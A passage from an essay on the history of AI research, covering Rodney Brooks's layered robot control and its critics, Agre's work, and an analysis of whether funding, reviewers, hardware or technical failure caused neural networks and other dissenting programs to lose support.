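Earlier mobile robots, such as SRI's Shakey, needed a model of their surroundings and a plan before they could move. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, pointed out that engineers had specially arranged those surroundings and that almost nothing moved while the robots worked. Even with this help, the robots were painfully slow, mostly because interpreting the sensor data and building the model took so much computing. A robot cart at Stanford misjudged its position as shadows moved with the sun.

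Brooks divided the work by activity. In his subsumption architecture, each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior. An engineer gets the first layer working, leaves it alone and adds the next one on top. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, described three layers of his first robot, Allen, which measured distances with sonar:

1. Avoid: Every sonar echo counts as a push away from whatever reflected it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The robot adds up the pushes and, if the total is large enough, moves in that direction. A separate reflex stops it when something is right in front. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurried away.
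2. Wander: Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random direction, adds the pushes from obstacles to it, and sends the sum in place of the first layer's own command.
3. Explore: This layer looks for a distant place and picks the direction toward it, which replaces the random one. The robot then adds the pushes as before.

For example, if the explore layer directs the robot north with a strength of 1, and a box one meter to the east repels it west with equal strength, the robot heads northwest. Once the box is two meters away, its repulsion has fallen to a quarter, and the robot heads almost due north again. No part of the robot plans the detour or stores the box's position.

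The layers do not share a memory, and no central program chooses between them. They consist of small machines that send messages to one another along wires. A higher layer can suppress a wire, blocking the lower layer's messages and sending its own instead. In later versions the block lasted only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it broke down, the lower layer regained control of the wire almost at once and the robot went on avoiding obstacles.

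The explore layer also checks how far the wheels have carried the robot and corrects the heading, since the pushes may have turned the robot off course.

All this took very little computing. Brooks's group fitted three layers onto a single chip with 256 logic gates and put copies in two toy cars, Tom and Jerry. The cars chased moving objects but stayed a little way behind, because one layer steered them toward the object while another kept them from hitting it.

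### What Brooks concluded

Based on this work, Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look again when it needs to know something. He also argued, in his paper *Intelligence without Representation*, that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building most of an intelligent system.

A unit of abstraction is the kind of piece engineers divide a system into so that different people can work on different parts. In symbolic AI, vision researchers were supposed to produce a symbolic description of the scene, which reasoning researchers would use as their starting point. Brooks thought that no single description would suit every task. In a standard puzzle, a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what. A monkey that wanted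 to know whether the bananas were rotten would need different facts. Since nobody could say in advance what vision should deliver, Brooks preferred to build one behavior at a time and give each the sensing it needed. A retrospective by Jordanous, also called *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes Brooks's view that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide it into the right parts yet.

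Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He considered the opposite explanation, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start with them, but rejected it because symbolic robots performed worse than robots like his. This was a fair point about robots in 1990, but it was little evidence about programs that had no body to control.

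Embodied AI was an old idea. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), says Alan Turing thought that giving a machine a body would be a "sure" route to a thinking machine, but chose disembodied intelligence because the technology of the day made a body impractical. In 1948 Turing recommended games and codebreaking, which needed little contact with the outside world. Times Higher Education's *Out of the shady age* (2000) traces robots of Brooks's kind to W. Grey Walter, who worked in Bristol in the early 1950s. AI researchers had neglected this approach for some thirty years when Brooks took it up, by which time computers small enough for a robot to carry had improved a lot.

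### Bad reviews and a good post

In 1985 Brooks submitted his first paper on layered control to a journal, and both reviewers recommended rejection. The editor, George Bekey, published it anyway, and it became Brooks's most cited paper. In *Peer Review*, Brooks reproduces a harsher review of a philosophical paper he had sent to a conference. The reviewer called it an "extended, wandering complaint" with no scientific content. Brooks posted the review on his office door and added others as journals rejected the revised version, *Intelligence without Representation*. He later republished eight early papers in a book, *Cambrian Intelligence*, and described the opposition to them in his introductions.

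The conference reviewer was rude but reasonably complained that Dreyfus was the only philosopher Brooks cited, though several others had discussed the same questions. The journal editor overruled two reviewers, which shows that a journal could still publish an unpopular idea.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* in 1987 and printed it in 1991. The delay doesn't show that the journal obstructed Brooks, because the whole volume was late and his opponents waited about as long. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), which criticized Brooks's paper, reached the journal in November 1987. *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987), which defended the use of logic in AI, existed in draft by October 1987. Kirsh was still revising his introduction to the volume, *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, in October 1990.

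Nilsson's draft came from a workshop at MIT in June 1987, which is better evidence of Brooks's standing than the delay is. The National Science Foundation (1987) gave MIT $20,380 for the workshop. Eight sessions were planned, each with the founder of an approach to AI presenting it and a respected commentator criticizing it. The contents list in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 47* has the same pattern, with Kirsh's reply after Brooks's paper and Lawrence Birnbaum's after Nilsson's. Brooks's paper almost certainly came from the workshop too. If so, the organizers counted him among the founders of the field's fundamental approaches three years after he moved to MIT.

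Brooks had other kinds of influence. In 1987 he and David Chapman, an MIT student who was also attacking the standard view, helped decide which papers got into the American national AI conference as members of its program committee. At least two committee members reviewed each of the 715 submissions, and the conference accepted 149 (Forbus and Shrobe, 1987). By 1990 Brooks was an associate professor who led MIT's mobile robot group and edited a journal of computer vision. The Office of Naval Research, ARPA, Hughes, Siemens and Mazda supported his work.

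In 1991 Brooks won the Computers and Thought award, which the main international AI conference gives to young researchers. He was surprised to get it. The award came with a lecture and the right to publish a paper of any length without peer review, and he used 27 pages to explain where AI had gone wrong.

This is a weak case of suppression. Brooks met real hostility and lost some time, but he kept his funding, his post and his students. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a history of AI by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, describes him and his allies as outspoken people who loudly ridiculed the tradition. Brooks wrote that most revolutionary ideas are wrong, that most researchers who leave the herd go in a wrong direction of their own, and that he had been extraordinarily lucky. He doesn't claim that reviewers always suppress brilliant ideas.

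### What a creature without concepts cannot do

Kirsh agreed with Brooks that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, takes careful looking but little thought, because the shapes on the table largely determine which piece fits. He also accepted that a designer can often replace representation with control, since a creature that knows where and when to look has less to remember. But he doubted that these ideas could explain 97 percent of human activity, the share he took Brooks to be claiming.

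Kirsh argued that such a creature lacks concepts. To have the concept of red, it must grasp what red apples and red paint have in common and be able to consider whether some other thing might be red. That ability would let it recombine what it knows and think about situations that do not exist. He listed ordinary activities that need concepts even if they don't need a detailed model of the world, such as taking advice, recalling a similar case and leaving a reminder. The world can serve as its own model only for things that are present, and a person who puts a letter by the front door to mail it tomorrow is acting on something no sensor can detect today.

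Brooks had argued that reasoning was too slow and fragile to control a body in real time. Kirsh gave speech as a counterexample, because a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and those choices surely involve concepts. He admitted that nobody knew how people do this, but argued that if they can use concepts that quickly in speech, they might also do so in other activities.

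Kirsh also questioned what Brooks meant by representation. Brooks's robots had many wires whose signals varied with things in the room, such as the distance to a wall. If such signals count as representations, Allen had plenty. Kirsh concluded that Brooks must have meant symbols that a system can combine and manipulate. This reading makes Brooks's claim narrower and more plausible. By 1991 Brooks was more careful himself, writing that *complete* models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

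Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that they needed robots to do so. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, because it was not built as a toy for AI research and other users keep changing it. Experiments there are cheap, and researchers don't have to spend a year on wheels and cameras before they can study the problem that interests them. Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built a "softbot", or software robot, for this purpose. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a version that could send mail and move files, and that used the early internet's search tools as its sensors.

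Brooks had distinguished situatedness, which means dealing with the here and now instead of an abstract description, from embodiment, which means having a body that acts and feels the results. The softbot was situated but not embodied, and so are today's AI agents, which run a command on a computer, read the result and decide what to try next. They have become useful for many kinds of office and programming work. Etzioni was right about the environment, though he had expected it to help with classical AI problems such as planning, and the agents that now work in it are neural networks.

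### Agre's attempt at reform

Philip Agre, a doctoral student in the same laboratory as Brooks, wanted to change how AI researchers thought about people. He had arrived knowing little besides mathematics and computers, and for years he could not find an original thesis topic. Each of his ideas about how a machine could learn concepts led back to the same mathematical structure, which others had already worked out.

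He then began to write down small events from his own life in great detail. He called one kind a "hassle", a small problem that kept recurring in a routine, such as silverware sliding into the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. After a couple of years he no longer believed that people get through the day by making plans and carrying them out. They seemed mostly to improvise with familiar things. He found words for this in the work of Dreyfus, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, after teaching himself to stop reading philosophy as the specification of a machine.

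Nobody stopped Agre from doing any of this. A foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and both it and, later, ARPA kept funding him through months when he read a great deal of philosophy and literary theory. But his colleagues could not recognize his criticism as criticism. He later explained why, and his best example is the word "planning".

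In AI, a plan was technically a symbolic structure, much like a computer program, that a robot builds and then executes. But researchers also used the word for any process that organizes behavior. When Agre said that people seldom plan, he was denying the technical theory, but his colleagues thought he was denying that any coherent process determines what people do next, which seemed absurd to them.

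Agre's colleagues could make no sense of his view as a claim about people, so they treated it as a proposal for a better program and asked to see it. They said everybody would believe him if it solved problems better than anyone else's. Agre and Chapman took up the challenge. Agre's program RA stacked simulated blocks without a finished plan, reasoning through its situation from scratch as quickly as it could. Pengi, which Chapman wrote with some help from Agre, played a video game in a similar way.

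However, the two had to borrow some parts of their programs from the tradition they were criticizing. RA could tell the blocks apart because each block came with its name attached, as if the program's symbols were part of the world. Pengi saw its world from above and had no body to give it a particular location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. A person washing dishes doesn't have this problem, because most of the world is out of reach and the sink stays where it is. Agre came to think that both programs repeated some of the confusions he had set out to expose.

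When the programs ran, other researchers described them in the old vocabulary. They could say that Pengi had knowledge and executed plans, and was therefore nothing new. Some liked the technique and called it "reactive planning", a phrase Brooks considered an oxymoron. The technique suited the Pentagon, which had become interested in battlefield robots, and Agre suspected this was one reason people cited the Pengi paper so much.

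By then his colleagues had replaced his original claim, that the idea of planning gives a false picture of ordinary life, with a question about how well programs perform. How well a program plays a game without a plan can't establish or refute his claim, because it isn't evidence about how people wash dishes.

The demand for a working program protected the field from a lot of vague talk, and Brooks did very well under it. Agre found the flaws in RA and Pengi by building the programs, and he might never have noticed those flaws on paper. But AI researchers applied the demand unevenly. According to Agre, they compared their programs with people when it was convenient, but when a critic said they had misunderstood people, they answered that they were studying knowledge in general.

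Agre gave up hope of a revolution. He proposed what he called a critical technical practice, in which researchers would keep building systems but treat a stubborn failure as a possible sign of a mistake in their basic ideas, and use history and philosophy to look for that mistake. He then left computing for social science.

His work is best described as having undergone absorption, in which a field adopts a dissenter's techniques but not the criticism behind them. Absorption differs from suppression in that the dissenter may get citations, money and invitations. It can still harm the field, because researchers who have adopted a technique may believe they have already dealt with the objection that led to it, whereas a program that reviewers reject at least remains visible as an alternative.

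### Vacuum cleaners, games and the return of the map

Robotics absorbed Brooks's layers in much the same way. By 1991 other researchers were putting symbolic planners on top of reactive layers, so that the layers kept the robot safe while the planner decided where it should go. Brooks dismissed these hybrids as a way to postpone the limits of reasoning systems a little. But by 2000 designers commonly combined the two, with little controversy. Brooks had also moderated his position. In the early 1990s, his *New Approaches to Robotics* reported that robots of his kind were using representations, plans, goals and learning, though not in the traditional centralized way.

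Brooks's greatest practical success was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which he co-founded. He says that it came directly from the subsumption architecture and has sold over 30 million units, more than any other robot. He had first suggested robot vacuum cleaners in the paper that the conference reviewer called a wandering complaint. The Roomba vindicated his program for this kind of machine by showing that cheap robots could do useful work in ordinary houses without a central model, for the reasons he had given.

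In 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to map the home, which helped it clean in straight rows and return after recharging to where it had stopped. Brooks had been right that a robot could manage without a map when computing was scarce, but once computing became cheap, his company's engineers found a map worth having, as Kirsh's argument about absent things would lead one to expect.

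Brooks also counts behavior trees among the descendants of his architecture. Most video games use these branching lists of behaviors and priorities to control their characters. Behavior trees may descend from his work, but they kept its control scheme without its philosophy. A game character has no physical body and doesn't need to sense anything, because the program already holds the exact position of every object. In Unreal, one of the most popular game engines, behavior trees usually read from a blackboard, a shared store of facts of the kind Brooks had tried to do without.

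### Language first, bodies later

Brooks's larger ambition was to build human-level intelligence. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience to take on increasingly abstract tasks. The robot, Cog, learned skills such as reaching toward objects it could see. Its builders stopped work in about 2003, when Cog was still nowhere near abstract thought.

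Language models then learned to write, translate and reason from text, without bodies, while a robot that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen remained a research project. This counts heavily against Brooks's claim that AI researchers needed to build the body first, but it supports his claim that moving and sensing are the harder part. These abilities may have taken billions of years to evolve because they are difficult, but that doesn't mean engineers have to solve the problems in the same order.

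Robotics has since borrowed from disembodied AI. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot controller, RT-2, from a neural network already trained on text and pictures from the web. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, the robot chose a toy dinosaur, although nobody had shown it how to respond to that request. RT-2 succeeded at 62 percent of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32 percent for an earlier controller without the web training. Many leading learned controllers now work this way. They connect cameras to motors without a hand-built map or a programmed planner, which Brooks would have liked in 1986. But they also depend on knowledge that no robot acquired through its own body, and they draw much more on the neural networks of Hinton and LeCun than on the subsumption architecture.

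Other methods overtook Brooks's program as a route to general intelligence, but his interest in bodies has come back into fashion. In a recent post that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Brooks wrote that embodied AI "is having its moment in the sun now". Investors have put billions of dollars into humanoid robots, and Brooks has become one of the best-known critics of such robots.

In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people at work, because videos leave out touch. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, and a person with numbed fingertips takes about four times as long to light a match. Speech and vision systems could learn from huge collections of recordings, but nobody has a comparable collection for touch. He also warned people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot, because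 it stores a lot of energy and can hurt someone if it falls. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but anyone can check these arguments without trusting him.

The best evidence against Brooks is what robots have learned to do without touch. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, reported that a robot using its controller had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The controller used cameras and joint positions, and the robots had simple grippers for hands. That month Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. These results show that useful manual work requires less touch than his argument implies.

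They do not yet show humanlike dexterity. Placing the same kinds of metal part in a fixture all day is much easier than finding a key in a pocket. Figure put touch sensors in the fingertips of its next model, which suggests that its engineers also thought cameras were not enough. If robots like that one become good with their hands, Brooks will have been right about the need for touch, but wrong about humanoids.

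## Which features of the field caused the exclusion

The third premise of the argument is that minority programs lost support because of how the field was organized, not because of the evidence. The histories of these programs include both causes. Rosenblatt had powerful critics, but he also had a training problem he could not solve, so his case alone can't show which mattered more.

A research program needs money, people, machines and a method that works, and the lack of any one of them can stop it. Hooker (2020) makes this point in *The Hardware Lottery* with the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Evidence that a program lacked one of these therefore doesn't show that supplying it would have saved the program, since others may have been missing too.

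### Seven possible causes

Each possible cause would leave different evidence behind.

- Few funders: One or two agencies pay for most of a field, so a single refusal can end a program. If this mattered, programs that the main agency refused should have survived wherever other money was available.
- Powerful spokesmen: A famous researcher's opinion puts others off, even if the researcher never blocks anyone. People would say they stayed away because of that person, and newcomers would arrive after the person died or left.
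- Peer review by rivals: One school judges another school's work and marks it down. Reviewers would give the same paper different scores depending on which school it seemed to come from.
- Control of computers: A group cannot test its idea because others have the machines. It would have had a definite experiment ready and nothing to run it on.
- Training of students: Courses and textbooks leave a program out, so few newcomers learn it. Students would become scarce before the program's results got worse.
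- Overselling by the dissenters: A program promises too much and disappoints its funders. They would mention the broken promises, and rivals who had broken similar promises would have suffered too.
- Technical failure: The method does not work with the knowledge and machines of the time. Well-funded people who wanted it to work would get stuck, whoever paid them and wherever they lived.

| Cause | Perceptron, 1957–1971 | Neural networks, 1995–2012 | Dreyfus | Brooks |
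|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few funders | ARPA had most of the money, and ONR could offer little | Universities, companies and CIFAR all paid | RAND and the National Science Foundation supported his book | ONR, ARPA and several companies paid him |
| Powerful spokesmen | Few people challenged Minsky and Papert's judgment of layered networks | Rivals were eminent, but so was LeCun | Papert objected to giving him any credit | He attacked his laboratory's tradition and kept his post |
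| Peer review by rivals | Some people at ARPA apparently distrusted SRI's perceptron background | Network papers did worse, but may have been weaker | RAND delayed his paper, then released it | Two reviewers rejected his first robot paper, and the editor overruled them |
| Control of computers | SRI had no computer for simulations until 1964 | Anyone could buy graphics chips | He built nothing | His robots needed very little computing |
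| Training of students | The main early collection of AI papers left networks out | At least one student heard that networks did not work | He had no program for students to join | He had students at MIT |
| Overselling | Rosenblatt and the press promised far too much | The boom of the 1980s had raised hopes | His opponents did the overselling | Cog never came near abstract thought |
| Technical failure | Three groups failed to train layered networks | SVMs did about as well, and large networks took too long to train | He proposed no machine | His layers did not lead to human-level intelligence |

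Overselling can't explain why neural networks lost their support in the 1960s while symbolic AI kept its own, because both sides oversold. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), an engineering review with a long historical part, attributes the first AI winter partly to the perceptron's press coverage in 1958 and partly to the criticism over XOR. Discover Magazine's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* adds weak electronics and cuts in government funding. But Simon's forecasts of 1957 were about as extravagant as Rosenblatt's, and symbolic AI went on attracting money for years. It lost support over its promises only later, in Britain after Lighthill's report and in the United States after the expert systems boom. According to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), by the 1990s companies associated AI so strongly with hype that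 its methods sold better under other names.

Perceptron research suffered the heaviest losses, at a time when one agency had most of the money. Dreyfus and Brooks met the most hostility, but both had successful careers. This suggests that the number of funders matters more than how the leaders of a field behave. But perceptron research also had the worst technical problem, so we can't separate the two causes using only these four cases.

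Student training probably did more to prolong the exclusion than to start it. Olazaran cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who compared a settled scientific result to a ship in a bottle. Once the glue has dried and the strings are cut, it is hard to believe the ship was ever a bundle of sticks. A student who joined AI in 1975 would have learned that neural networks had failed, but not how much of that conclusion was opinion.

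### Neural networks outside the United States

Other countries offer a rough test, because ARPA did not control the budgets in Kyiv, Tokyo or Helsinki. Neural networks should have advanced faster there if American institutions were the main obstacle, and run into the same difficulties if the obstacle was technical. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI yet they're being written out* (2024) points out that the familiar story of an AI winter beginning around 1970 is mainly a North American one.

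In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who worked in Kyiv, published a way to train networks with several layers. It became known as the group method of data handling. Each unit takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs

z = a + bx + cy + dx² + ey² + fxy.

Ordinary regression picks the six coefficients that bring z as close as possible to the correct final answer. The trainer does this for many pairs of inputs, keeps the units that do best on examples set aside for testing, and feeds their outputs into the next layer, which learns the same way. Training stops when another layer no longer helps. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

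Ivakhnenko trained every unit to give the final answer, which got around the problem that stopped the groups at Stanford and SRI. One of his units can compute XOR by itself, with z = x + y − 2xy. But the method fails if the task is to tell whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Any two of the inputs together carry no information about the answer, so regression gives every unit in the first layer the same constant output, ½, and the next layer receives no information about the inputs. Backpropagation can solve this problem because it trains the layers together.

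Japan had a larger community. In a first-person account published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a theorist, evidently Amari, recalls that mathematical research on the brain "continued unabated" in Japan through the 1960s and 1970s. A large brain research project led by Masao Ito of the University of Tokyo deliberately included theorists.

Fukushima's employer, the broadcaster NHK, had its own reasons to study vision. *Television and the Origins of Visual Pattern Recognition AI in Japan* (Hsiung, 2024) traces his network to work on compressing television signals and to models of how the eye and brain pick out features. Fukushima later called himself "a lucky man" to have worked there, according to Asia Business Daily's *Another Godfather of AI, Kunihiko Fukushima*. The article adds that Japan, whose economy was growing fast, could invest heavily in new technology.

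Fukushima's 1979 network, the Neocognitron, was a convolutional network like LeCun's later ones, but it learned differently. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) explains that Fukushima either set the connections in advance or let the units compete. The unit that responded most strongly to a pattern became more sensitive to it, so training didn't require correct answers. Schmidhuber's timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), records that LeCun and his colleagues applied backpropagation to this kind of network in 1989.

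That was ten years after the Neocognitron and 22 years after Amari had used gradient descent to train multilayer networks. Amari and Fukushima both worked in Japan, where no American agency could have stopped anyone from combining their ideas.

Something similar happened in Finland. Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation there in 1970, and Teuvo Kohonen was building a leading neural network group near Helsinki in the same decade. Kohonen's best-known invention, the self-organizing map of 1982, arranges units on a grid and assigns each new example to the unit whose weights resemble it most. That unit and its neighbors then move their weights slightly toward the example. Over time, similar examples end up close together on the grid. The map is useful for exploring data, but it has no hidden layers and does not use Linnainmaa's mathematics.

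These histories support a social explanation of why so few Americans worked on neural networks in the 1970s. The research continued where employers had other reasons to fund it, so a reasonable researcher could have continued despite the evidence available at the time. But technical causes better explain the slow progress abroad. Researchers in three countries had money, posts and some of the right ideas, yet by 1985 none of them had a network that could have displaced symbolic AI.

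The comparison is imperfect because researchers abroad read the American literature, their communities were small, and Soviet computers lagged behind American ones. Foreign governments could also prefer symbolic AI without ARPA's influence. In the 1980s, Japan's most ambitious AI effort, the Fifth Generation project, focused on computers designed for logic programming.

### Two explanations without villains

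Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor fetches those numbers through a single channel and spends much of its time waiting for them, while GPUs carry out many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

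Software also contributed to the exclusion of connectionists. Students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, which are good at expressing logical rules but clumsy for neural networks. Connectionists mostly wrote their own programs in lower-level languages and had no convenient shared tools until the 1990s and 2000s.

The hardware lottery explains the timing of the ImageNet victory well, but the 1960s and 1970s less well. Hooker writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors. This is too strong, since LeCun trained networks with several layers on workstations in the late 1980s. Small experiments were possible even earlier, so weak hardware does not explain why so few people tried them.

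Research programs that win the hardware lottery also have some influence over which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point, following Kuhn, who thought that a dominant paradigm shapes the tools scientists develop. Companies built special computers for LISP in the 1980s because symbolic AI had customers. GPUs are a better example of luck, because video game players paid for their development.

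Today's chips may be excluding some current research programs. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have a market. Capsule networks, an attempt to make image recognition less sensitive to rotation, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could hold back text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. Text diffusion is a weaker example than capsule networks because many text diffusion models are transformers.

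Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, offers another explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps at first, but progress then levels off. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods, mainly search and learning, that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Besides chess, Go and vision, he cites a speech recognition competition that the Pentagon's research agency sponsored in the 1970s. Statistical methods that needed much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

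If Sutton is right, fair-minded reviewers could reject the eventual winner for many years. Suppose a system built on expert knowledge gets 80 percent of cases right and hardly benefits from more computing power. A learning system starts at 50 percent and gains five percentage points each time computing power doubles, which happens every two years. The learning system would need twelve years to catch up. A panel that awards three-year grants on the basis of results would correctly rank it second four times in a row.

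This fits the long contest between symbolic AI and neural networks, and the defeat of hand-designed features in 2012. It needs some adjustment for SVMs, which also learned from examples and contained little human knowledge. SVMs with kernels scaled poorly because they compare examples with one another, and ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures form about 720 billion pairs. Practical systems had to use simpler SVMs that relied on hand-designed features.

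Sutton's examples are all successes, however, so they can't show how often a general method that needs more computing turns out to be a dead end. The systems he cites also use more human knowledge than he suggests. Deep Blue's builders tuned how it scored positions with help from grandmasters, and convolutional networks have built into them the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

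Hooker and Sutton disagree about how much of this was luck. Hooker thinks different chips might have produced a different winner, while Sutton thinks the direction was predictable and only the date was uncertain. Either explanation could account for much of the exclusion without anyone behaving badly. But if Hinton's story is accurate, a reviewer said that neural network papers had no place at a machine learning conference, and neither explanation accounts for that.

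### Evidence from other sciences

AI's history has only a few cases, so larger studies of other fields can help show how much eminent people and reviewers matter. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They sorted papers into subfields by subject and compared the dead scientists' subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive, about 34,000 subfields in all.

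After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Non-collaborators' papers in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while those in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they cited different literature.

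The stars had seldom blocked anyone directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant proposals, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge such an eminent scientist. After a star's death, outsiders published about 18 percent more papers in subfields where the star had been especially well funded, and about 1 percent more elsewhere. Surviving collaborators also seem to have helped keep outsiders out. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders published about 14 percent more papers where few collaborators sat on grant panels, and no more where many did. These comparisons between subfields are weaker evidence than the main result, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

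The newcomers did not publish more papers overall. They shifted some of their work from other subjects, so it is unclear whether science as a whole gained.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at an American medical school with 150 proposals and 142 reviewers. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 0 to 10, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Because the assignment was random, closeness must have caused the difference. The most likely reason is that experts notice more flaws.

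The result about novelty is less secure. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined subject keywords that no earlier paper in a medical database had combined. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, the author's record and other features. Without adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. The adjusted figure also comes from a subset of only 689 scores, covering about 50 proposals. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may have been worse on average. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, while a little novelty seemed to help.

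Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. For example, reviewers were no harsher on novel proposals in their own area than on novel proposals in other areas. If the same is true in AI, replacing selfish reviewers with fair ones might not help unusual research much.

Both studies concern medical research, where scientists mostly share basic assumptions and work in thousands of small subfields. Reviewers were judging unfamiliar ideas rather than the work of a rival school. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that their results apply to industry, or to fields that need expensive equipment, where insiders would probably take over after a star scientist died. AI research needed scarce computers early on and needs expensive ones now. AI also lacks a comparable natural experiment, since Minsky lived until 2016, after neural networks had become the dominant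 approach.

The finding that carries over best is that a field's leaders can keep people out without taking any action against them. A student who avoids neural networks because famous researchers think they are hopeless has not been suppressed. But the field still loses the student, and an investigation of unfair grant decisions would not detect the loss.

The third premise is therefore wrong as stated, because it treats social causes as an alternative to technical ones. Neural networks first lost support largely because researchers could not train them, and later because other methods worked equally well. Concentrated funding, the leaders' reputations and the training of students then kept more people away, for longer, than the technical problems justified. Researchers abroad made slow progress even without ARPA, which suggests that neural networks would have succeeded some years earlier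 without those social causes, but probably not decades earlier.

### How narrow AI research is now

Neural networks are now the dominant research program, and some researchers worry that the field is again neglecting alternatives. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for signs of this in an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers. They picked out the AI papers and used software to group words that tend to occur together into several hundred topics.

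They measured diversity in three ways. One measure, balance, is high when papers are spread evenly over topics. Another adds up how different the topics are from each other, however few papers each has. The third, known as the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two ideas:

D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every ordered pair. It amounts to the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. If a field splits evenly between two topics at a distance of 1, D is 0.5. If 90 percent of the papers are on one of them, D falls to 0.18.

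Balance and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, so AI research became more varied during the first years of deep learning's success. Both leveled off from 2017. The third measure started to grow earlier and also leveled off. Other topic models and other ways of choosing the papers gave broadly similar results, with some declines in the last years.

Research involving companies was narrower than other research on all three measures, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online advertising and computing infrastructure, and did relatively little research on health, ethics or methods other than deep learning. The gap was less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organizations, and many of their estimates were too imprecise to show a difference. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest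 organizations, along with Google and Microsoft, though these rankings are also imprecise.

These figures are a poor guide to the present because the data end in August 2020, before language models took over much of the field. They also measure the wrong kind of diversity for the argument about dissenting programs, because a topic can be an application, such as medical scans or recommending films, as well as a method. If every researcher used the same kind of neural network on a different problem, the field would look very diverse by these measures but would still have only one research program. The steep rise after 2012 may partly reflect the spread of deep learning to new uses.

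The cost of testing an unpopular idea may matter more than the number of topics. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton needed two GPUs to show that most other computer vision researchers were wrong. By 2020, training the language model GPT-3 cost more than $12 million, according to an estimate Hooker cites. Researchers whose idea works only at that scale must persuade a company or a government to pay for the experiment.

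## The dissenters who stayed wrong, and those not yet decided

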